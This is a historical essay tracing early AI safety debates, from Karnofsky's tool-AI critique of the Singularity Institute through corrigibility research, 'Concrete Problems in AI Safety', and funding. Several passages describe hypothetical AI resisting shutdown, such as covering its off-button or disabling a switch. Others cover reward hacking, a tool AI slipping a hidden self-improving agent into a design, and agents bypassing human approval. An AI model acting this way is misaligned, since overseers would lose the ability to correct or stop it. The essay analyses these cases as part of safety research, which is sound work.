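An agent would replace the last step with "carry out the best action". Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose either version for nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson gave spoken answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best guesses with a score for each. He therefore expected AGI to start out as a tool, and thought people could use it to work out how to build a safe agent. He complained that the institute simply assumed an AGI would be an agent, and that Omohundro had put this assumption into his definition of AI.

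Karnofsky's tool differs from the "Oracle AI" that the institute sometimes discussed, which has its own goals and answers questions because people have confined it. The tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it is not programmed to bring about a result. If it needed more data, it would report that and leave people to collect it.

In 2011 he told Tallinn that it would be enormously dangerous because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted, and he worried that someone would use it to take over the world. He thought research on Friendliness would not prevent that, because a greedy owner would ignore the research.

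Tallinn answered that anyone could turn the tool into an agent with a trivial "master" program that keeps asking it what to do next and then does it. In his example, the program asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and sends them. He added that competing groups would have a reason to stop waiting for human approval. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless the owner connects the two, and that doing so was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

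Karnofsky and Tallinn traced much of their disagreement to probabilities. Tallinn summarised Karnofsky as being at least 99% sure that three things would all be true: the first AGI would be a tool, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. If the three are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7%. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position, and that specialised AI would most likely make the institute's work obsolete before any AGI existed. A year later he raised the same objection against the institute, that it relied on a scenario in which too many separate things had to happen.

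### Yudkowsky's reply on tools

In June 2012 Yudkowsky answered that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and not a program. He thought reporting a machine's results to people was much harder than it looked. If a player asks Deep Blue why she should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible games. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the resulting protein folds as the machine predicts.

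Designers could reward the machine for plans that users understand, but then it would choose its words for their effect on the user. Yudkowsky gave an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which ends the disease at no cost. The example depends on a machine that selects its reports by their results, and the machine Karnofsky sketched does not do this. It shows what could go wrong if designers tried to make the reports more useful.

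Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software only advises people. Cars correct a skid without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because waiting for a person would do more harm than good. He added that many respected researchers had proposed other "obvious" solutions, so the institute had not been negligent in failing to discuss this one. He also argued that people would need the same specialists to find hidden faults in either kind of machine.

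Karnofsky was not persuaded, because the developers of Google Maps had found a way to make its results clear even though it does not think like a driver. Yudkowsky offered a harder case, the program that won a million-dollar prize from Netflix for predicting which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would struggle to say why it had made a given prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good displays for explaining its predictions too. He also thought the appeal to specialists raised the standard the institute had to meet, because a group that offers donors expertise on every aspect of AI risk, rather than a single theory it can show them, has to show that its people are exceptional.

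### Later systems did not stay tools

Karnofsky was largely right about how general-purpose AI would start. The first widely used chatbots answered questions and left people to act on the answers, and researchers could experiment on them long before anyone trusted them with much.

But developers soon connected the same models to web browsers, email and programming tools. Many of these agents run on a loop much like Tallinn's master program. Software prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, sends back the result and repeats. Companies sell these agents because customers would rather have a task done than read instructions for doing it. Driverless taxis also connect route planning to the car. Yudkowsky's argument about the drawbacks of human approval predicted this better than Karnofsky's appeal to reasonable people.

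Karnofsky had also expected people to understand how the brain makes predictions and then program a computer to do the same. Instead, developers trained neural networks, and nobody fully understands how those networks work. This makes it hard to provide the clear report that was supposed to keep a tool safe.

### The institute as an organisation

Karnofsky thought a group making such large claims should have won over more impressive people. In 2011 Tallinn had quoted praise for Yudkowsky from Moshe Looks, whom he called Google's lead AGI developer, but this was a general remark, reported second-hand. Karnofsky wanted people to endorse the institute's specific arguments on the record. He doubted that even Thiel and Kurzweil, its most famous supporters, would do so, because Thiel seemed to want faster innovation and Kurzweil seemed to rely on transparency and strong institutions for safety.

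Karnofsky also saw little sign that the institute tested itself. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, and they often pointed him to Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. He had enjoyed the essays, but he compared them to a good series on basketball, which doesn't prove that its author can play. A successful business or a major prize would have impressed him more. The staff published little and seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training. The 2009 theft added to his doubts about how well they ran the institute.

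Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation because the stakes were so high. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning and noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar did too.

Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, agreed with many of the complaints about past competence. He thought others were mistaken, including the one about tools, but conceded that the institute had never answered them in clear writing. He listed what had changed since September 2011:

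- the institute had a strategic plan, a donor database and monthly progress reports;
- three or four people regularly checked the bank accounts;
- staff kept logs of their work and tracked the cost of major projects;
- it had hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain Yudkowsky's decision theory in a form that academics could follow.

He said the list showed only that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". When he became director and telephoned its advisers, most said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. He said many of the missing practices were in a beginners' handbook on running nonprofits. Yudkowsky commented that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would do it had not succeeded.

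Karnofsky acknowledged that this candour counted in the institute's favour. But most of the improvements were administrative. They made the institute less likely to lose money again, without showing that its research was good.

### Adding safety later

By October 2013 MIRI was working mainly on mathematics. Critics could no longer say that it neglected research, so they asked whether it was doing the right research. In the transcript of the meeting, which MIRI (2014) edited for clarity, Yudkowsky said he had little hope of handing useful results to a reckless AGI project thirty years later, because the builders would have to design for safety from the start.

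Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers build very differently from a program that only has to solve a problem cheaply. He guessed that the easiest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and said a team concerned with safety would design something else.

Yudkowsky worried most about a machine that rewrites itself, because a mistake in one version could change the goals of all later ones. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving the goals, the chance that 1,000 rewrites all preserve them is only about 37%. He therefore wanted something like a mathematical proof for the part of the system that controls its changes. Other parts could be less rigorous. For example, it hardly matters how a proof was produced if the system checks every proof it uses.

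Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Designing for safety from the start needs the least technical work, but it requires persuading the builders to do it. Developers of language models have mostly added safety later, training a general system first and then training it to behave safely. This has produced usable products, but it is weak evidence about a machine that redesigns itself many times without people checking each change.

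### What a thousand successes prove

Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky distrusted all statistical evidence of safety. Yudkowsky said that he trusted it, but only for the cases it covered. If someone draws 1,000 balls at random from a barrel and none is faulty, a standard estimate puts the chance that the next one is faulty at 1 in 1,002. But that estimate holds only if the next ball comes from the same barrel, and a machine that becomes superintelligent will face choices unlike any its developers tested.

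Yudkowsky adapted the smiling faces from his dispute with Hibbard. He imagined an AI that has made people happy 10,000 times, but only as a way to produce smiles, and that stops making people happy once it can make smiling faces directly. Steinhardt and Amodei found this machine implausible. Steinhardt said that the world changes all the time, so an AI that crude would fail long before it became dangerous. Amodei suggested that a machine might have to be fairly safe to work at all.

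Yudkowsky answered that his machine understood the world well and that its programmers had misunderstood its goal. A machine with false beliefs makes bad predictions, which reveal the error, but a machine with the wrong goals can pursue them successfully without any such sign. Steinhardt and Amodei were right that a capable system must cope with unfamiliar situations, but that ability does not determine what it will try to achieve in them.

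Steinhardt preferred to study how a machine could learn its goals from people. He described programs that watch an expert drive and work out what the driver values, such as smooth roads over slippery ones. Yudkowsky had not heard of this approach, and would be impressed only if the program could form the idea of "slippery" by itself. When Steinhardt said he knew of nobody working on the general problem, Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in thirty years. Less than four years later, a group of researchers including Amodei and Christiano taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people choose between pairs of short videos.

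### Seeing inside the machine

Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI would be unsafe if it included a part that nobody fully understood. His example was a hypothetical Google vision program that recognised objects as well as a person does but had learned to do so statistically. Yudkowsky said he was basically happy to use such a part if people understood the learning method and the part only formed beliefs about the world. He would worry if it chose actions, especially changes to the machine itself, or if it was a mass of evolving programs that nobody understood. They agreed more on this point than Amodei had expected.

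Yudkowsky and Amodei disagreed more about whether people could understand a whole system. Yudkowsky imagined asking a tool AI how to cure malaria. It provides a design for a protein factory that also contains a small, self-improving AI, labelled as something that makes the cure more efficient. The explanation is too long to follow, but people build the factory anyway. Amodei replied that people could ask the machine to predict what would happen with and without that component. Yudkowsky thought such fixes were like whack-a-mole, because a powerful machine with the wrong goals would have a hundred other ways to cause trouble.

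Amodei called the difficulty of transparency the "linchpin point" of the debate. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out easier than he expected, it would be because an AI's thinking was easier to understand than he had thought. He was pessimistic because researchers usually looked for methods that worked and tried to understand them afterwards.

Yudkowsky was right about those priorities, but he misjudged which methods would succeed. In MIRI's transcript he says that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt corrects him, saying they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky also thought that a question-answering machine without goals might take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. Chatbots that could answer questions on almost any subject arrived within ten years. People still dispute whether such systems have goals, but developers did not need a theory of Friendly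 AI to build them.

### Mathematicians or machine learning researchers

MIRI was recruiting mathematicians. Muehlhauser wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" and found that technical problems attracted them more easily than questions of strategy. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best mix of skills. MIRI was then working on the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty in getting a machine to trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. Steinhardt had assumed that Yudkowsky considered it a real barrier to safe AI. Yudkowsky said that a future theory might avoid the obstacle, and that he valued the problem because it was precise enough for others to start working on.

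He thought most people who proposed designs for Friendly AI didn't look for flaws in them the way computer security experts would. Amodei objected that all his examples came from Friendly AI, a field too small to have any experts. Karnofsky thought people said foolish things about the subject because they had not taken it seriously yet, and that this would change once it became respectable. He considered the problem far too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and thought it needed a large academic field, like string theory. Muehlhauser pointed out that if the work were done in public, other people could use the results to build an unsafe AGI.

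The two sides also worked on a small problem together. Yudkowsky asked how to design a machine that pursues a goal but does not stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt suggested that it should pursue the goal as well as it can, subject to a strict rule that it shuts down whenever a signal arrives. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could obey this rule and still cover the button so that the signal never came. Steinhardt agreed, and thought the full problem depended on several others that researchers should solve first, beginning with how a machine can reason sensibly about its own place in the world.

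In a January 2014 conversation summarised by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that cultural distance kept other researchers away more than the difficulty of the argument did. Steinhardt said he would start with the harm that badly engineered software already causes and point out that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, but some people were not excited by the approach. It would probably have suited machine learning researchers, who went on to build general-purpose AI, better than an argument about superintelligence.

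### What the critics shared with the AGI builders

Like Goertzel and Wang, these critics expected people to learn about safety from working systems. Karnofsky also shared Goertzel's doubts about proof. But Goertzel wanted to build an autonomous mind and raise it well, while Karnofsky thought releasing a powerful agent was the most dangerous thing anyone could do. Amodei accepted the logic of the orthogonality thesis, which Goertzel considered misleading.

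Karnofsky also gave less weight to the common objections that AGI might be far off, less powerful than the institute expected, or willing to bargain with people, as people might bargain with mosquitoes if they could. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if these had been the only objections. Wang wanted AGI research to speed up, while Karnofsky advised donors who feared for humanity's survival to put their money in a fund until they found a better organisation to support.

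## How much did later AI safety research owe to these groups?

Later AI safety research got many of its people, much of its early money and some of its research problems from the groups of the early 2010s, but most of its methods came from machine learning. A resemblance between an early idea and a later one is weak evidence of influence, since two people can reach the same idea independently. An introduction, grant or citation with a known date is better evidence.

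### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Legg belonged to the AGI community before he helped found DeepMind. According to a profile in TIME, he was a software engineer when he read a book by Kurzweil and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He worked for Goertzel, and in 2003 he began a doctorate in Switzerland under Hutter, with a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

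DeepMind found its first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute. According to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), as retold in the Millicosm blog's *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Thiel and his firm then invested £1.4 million. Tallinn corrected an online post, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, by pointing out that his fund had joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

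Hassabis might have reached Thiel anyway. He had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel's attention by talking about chess. But few investors in 2010 wanted to fund AGI, and Thiel had been supporting the Singularity Institute for years. The institute's influence on DeepMind's technology is much harder to find. DeepMind's early systems used neural networks to learn Atari games by trial and error, and owed nothing obvious to Friendly AI. Mallaby writes, in a passage that LessWrong's *Book review* quotes, that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", though he shared the view that a single project had the best chance of building superintelligence safely.

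The founders did bring concerns about safety into the company. When Google bought it in 2014, the founders insisted, as conditions of the sale, that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee its work on AGI. Legg led a team on AGI safety and recruited Hutter in 2019. But according to the Millicosm review, the oversight board no longer exists and the company sells military technology to the government.

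### OpenAI and Anthropic

Hassabis also alarmed Elon Musk. Around 2012, Musk told Hassabis over lunch that he wanted to settle Mars to escape dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk soon invested in DeepMind. In July 2015 he argued with Google's co-founder Larry Page about the danger of AI, and later that year he helped to found OpenAI as a rival.

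Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Altman may be overstating Yudkowsky's role, since Metz and colleagues attribute the founding mainly to Musk's quarrel with Page and Musk's anger at losing DeepMind to Google. But Altman also recalled, in an interview covered by Fortune (2025), that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI project. Yudkowsky had taken AGI seriously for years, which could have mattered a good deal in that climate.

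Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, has suggested that concern about AI risk did a lot to create DeepMind and OpenAI and so sped up AI as a whole. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy reported this view without endorsing it. If the Singularity Institute did help the two companies to start, it achieved nearly the opposite of what it wanted. Nielsen's suggestion is hard to test, because by 2012 neural networks were improving quickly and large companies were already bidding for the people who built them.

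Amodei and other researchers left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. They had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and had become concerned about the danger from AI. Amodei had met Yudkowsky in 2013, but as a critic, so his later career is weak evidence that the institute's arguments persuaded him.

### A book, a button and a name

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the arguments about orthogonality, instrumental goals and the intelligence explosion to a much larger audience. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, and five months later he gave $10 million for research on AI safety. The timing suggests that the book helped persuade him to give, though Hassabis had already alarmed him about AI.

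"Corrigibility" (2015) had a narrower influence that is easier to trace. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, and they presented it at an AAAI workshop. They called a machine corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off. Suppose a machine expects a utility of 10 from finishing its job:

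- If it values being switched off at 0, it has reason to disable the off switch.
- If its designers raise that value to 12, it has reason to get itself switched off, for instance by frightening somebody.
- If they set the value at exactly 10, it gains nothing by interfering with the switch. But it also loses nothing if the switch breaks, so it has no reason to repair it.

Armstrong had proposed the third arrangement in 2010 under the name "utility indifference". The four researchers found no design that met all their requirements. Their term for the problem, "corrigibility", is still used, and Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models discusses how corrigible the models should be.

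The origin of "alignment", the usual name for the problem of giving AI the right goals, is less certain. Stuart Russell was speaking of "value alignment" in 2014. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute funded research on an "AI alignment problem" that included corrigible agents. MIRI also used the word in its research agenda and helped to spread it, but was not its only source.

### Puerto Rico and the money

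Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and the researchers Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014. In January 2015 the institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI, and circulated an open letter on making AI beneficial. More than 8,000 people signed the letter, including Stephen Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers.

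The letter came with a list of research topics, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Dewey had presented his value learner at AGI-11 and by then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The paper is one of the clearest links between the AGI conferences and mainstream AI, because Russell, a leading AI researcher, wrote it with Dewey, who had worked on the safety of AIXI-like agents.

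Six years earlier, the AAAI panel had been sceptical about an intelligence explosion and had suggested reassuring the public. Bostrom's book is one possible reason for the change in attitude. Another is that neural networks had become far better at recognising images and playing video games, which made powerful AI easier to imagine. The letter did not persuade everyone. In *Transcript* (2016), the interviewer Ariel Conn recalled watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, at which researchers repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

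Musk's $10 million gift made a large difference because the field was tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* put the budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million a year each, so the gift could have funded both for five years. The Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects in its first round. About a fifth of that, $1.5 million, was for a centre under Bostrom at Oxford, according to the institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Most of the other grants went to researchers outside the early groups.

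Open Philanthropy later gave far more. It recommended up to £13.4 million for the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018, and about $2.1 million for MIRI in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012. These grants kept the groups going but came too late to explain why machine learning researchers had taken up safety by 2016.

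### What "Concrete Problems" took from the earlier work

The case that modern safety research grew mainly from machine learning is easiest to test on the paper that set much of its agenda. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which a machine learning system could cause an accident, and illustrated them with a robot that cleans offices. The problems had different origins:

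| Problem | What the robot might do | Cited work from the early groups or AGI conferences | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | Armstrong's 2012 note on "reduced impact" | Measures of an agent's influence over its surroundings |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Ring and Orseau's delusion box; Dewey's papers | Faults in advertising systems; images that fool neural networks |
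| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone because nobody has time to check | None, though Christiano wrote an essay that it draws on | Learning from occasional rewards |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | None | A large literature on cautious learning, including robot helicopters |
| Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap | None | Statistics and econometrics |

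The early work appears mainly in the first two rows, which cover problems that Amodei and colleagues said had received less research. They suggested building more realistic delusion boxes, such as a simulation in which an agent could bend the light around its own camera. They also discussed an agent that tampers with the physical device that computes its reward, and credited MIRI with studying such problems "at a more philosophical level". Machine learning researchers had already done plenty of work on safe exploration and distributional shift.

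Even where Amodei and colleagues borrowed a problem, they changed how people would work on it. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box and loses 1 for each second it takes. A direct route takes three seconds and breaks a vase, and a detour takes five. The robot scores 7 for the direct route and 5 for the detour, so it breaks the vase. A penalty of 4 for changing the room lowers the direct route's score to 3, so the robot takes the detour. But if the penalty covers every change, whoever causes it, the robot also has a reason to stop people from moving the vase. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising only the difference from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, and testing the idea in a simple simulated room full of vases, which researchers could start doing at once without a theory of superintelligence.

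*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deliberately left out superintelligence. It argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. Olah (2016) made much the same point when he announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, calling most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper also doubted that whole systems could be proved safe, but suggested that a highly reliable "core" might keep the rest of a system in order. Yudkowsky had said something similar in 2013 about the part of a machine that controls its changes to itself.

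The paper has stronger personal and financial ties to the early groups than its text suggests. Of its six authors, Christiano had attended the institute's mathematics workshop in 2012, and Amodei and Steinhardt had debated with Yudkowsky the following year. The acknowledgements list Legg, Orseau, Dewey, Karnofsky, Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Marcello Herreshoff, who had been at the same workshop as Christiano. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's work.

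Machine learning researchers would probably have studied accidents even without the early groups. Engineers had already seen systems meet their objectives in unintended ways, as when an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time acted as a radio and picked up signals from a nearby computer. But without those groups, researchers might have kept treating such cases as separate bugs for longer, and they would have had less reason to ask whether the problem would grow worse as machines became more capable.

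### After 2016

The same people continued to connect the two kinds of research. Christiano, Amodei, Legg and Jan Leike, who like Legg had done his doctorate under Hutter, worked on the 2017 backflip experiment. Its method, which developers later adapted for chatbots, used neural networks, though, and had little in common with AIXI. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a DeepMind team that included Krakovna, Orseau and Legg continued the work on side effects, citing Armstrong's research on low-impact AI and thanking him for comments.

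Influence also went the other way. In 2016 MIRI added a research agenda on machine learning, which it described in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* as preparation for the possibility that AGI would resemble existing systems.

MIRI's older mathematical research has become rare at the conferences where most AI safety papers now appear. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that "agent foundations", the most theoretical group of topics, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The fall is less dramatic than it sounds. The 2020 percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations, and researchers in this area often publish online instead of at conferences. The share also fell because the number of papers on language models grew quickly.

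### Hibbard and Russell

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposed three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) compared these with his own AGI-12 paper and found them very similar. Hibbard's design also learns what people value and then tries to satisfy those values. Both men suggested showing people possible futures and asking what they thought, Russell with films and Hibbard with interactive visualisations.

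In Hibbard's design, one agent learns what people value before another acts. But Russell, like Dewey, wanted a machine that remains uncertain about those values as it acts, and this uncertainty gives it a reason to let people switch it off.

Hibbard said that his paper had been "largely forgotten" and called Russell's agreement "a form of vindication", but he did not claim that Russell had taken anything from him. Russell also had his own earlier work to draw on. In 1998 he proposed inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for doing so, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Hibbard regretted not citing that research in his paper. The likeness suggests that the idea came naturally to anybody who thought about machines that maximise utility, and it is not evidence that Hibbard influenced Russell.

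### How historians and critics tell the story

Most histories give the early groups a larger role than the reference list of "Concrete Problems" suggests. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and says that "Concrete Problems" turned their philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. This account fits reward hacking and side effects better than safe exploration. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) also mentions Bostrom and Yudkowsky but adds older roots in safety engineering, the ethics of technology and the social study of science.

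Critics see AI safety's origins as a problem. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) described the field as a community held together partly by online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. In a passage quoted in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), they wrote that its members are generally interested in "preventing catastrophic long-term events". According to Bo and colleagues' summary, Ahmed's group and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) argue that the field's ties to effective altruism and related movements made its members think alike and excluded outsiders. The overlap between the early groups supports part of this criticism.

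Gebru and Torres went further and argued that the pursuit of AGI comes from a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority. They traced these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. The early groups' links to transhumanism are well documented, but the origin of a belief, such as the belief that a capable machine would resist being switched off, does not show whether it is true.

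Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) opens with Yudkowsky and his hopes for perfect health and immortality. Henry Farrell reviewed it under the title *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025). The book is a useful reminder that the Singularity Institute began with enormous hopes for AI and developed its fears later. It has less on the many researchers who came to AI safety through machine learning and never shared those hopes.

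Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate AI safety had become from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased software. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-author links were between researchers in the same field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record by the study's keywords, so many researchers work in both fields. The figures also cover only co-authorship, which is weak evidence of where researchers' ideas came from.

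People in the field have replied that the critics describe only part of it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed peer-reviewed research, found work on a wide range of risks throughout the life of an AI system, and argued from this that AI safety should not be equated with existential risk. This is a fair reply about the field as a whole but a weaker one about its origins, because the review left out preprints and online forums, where the early groups published much of their work. Legg instead criticized the pessimists, telling TIME that later research had dealt with many of the early difficulties, such as getting machines to understand human values, but that many pessimists had not changed their views in response.

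### What became of the groups

Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from raising money or hiring since 2020. Being part of a university had helped the institute at first, but it also let the university close it while donors were still willing to fund it.

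MIRI announced in January 2024 that it had turned to policy and public communication. It no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, and it wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. The new work resembled the movement-building that MIRI had earlier given up for mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares made the public case for a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The same year, MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* set out research questions for governments, including whether countries could deter one another from building dangerous AI by threatening to sabotage such projects.

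The AGI conferences still take place every year, and the eighteenth was in Reykjavik in August 2025. Some of the world's largest companies now also aim to build general intelligence, but they present most of their work elsewhere.
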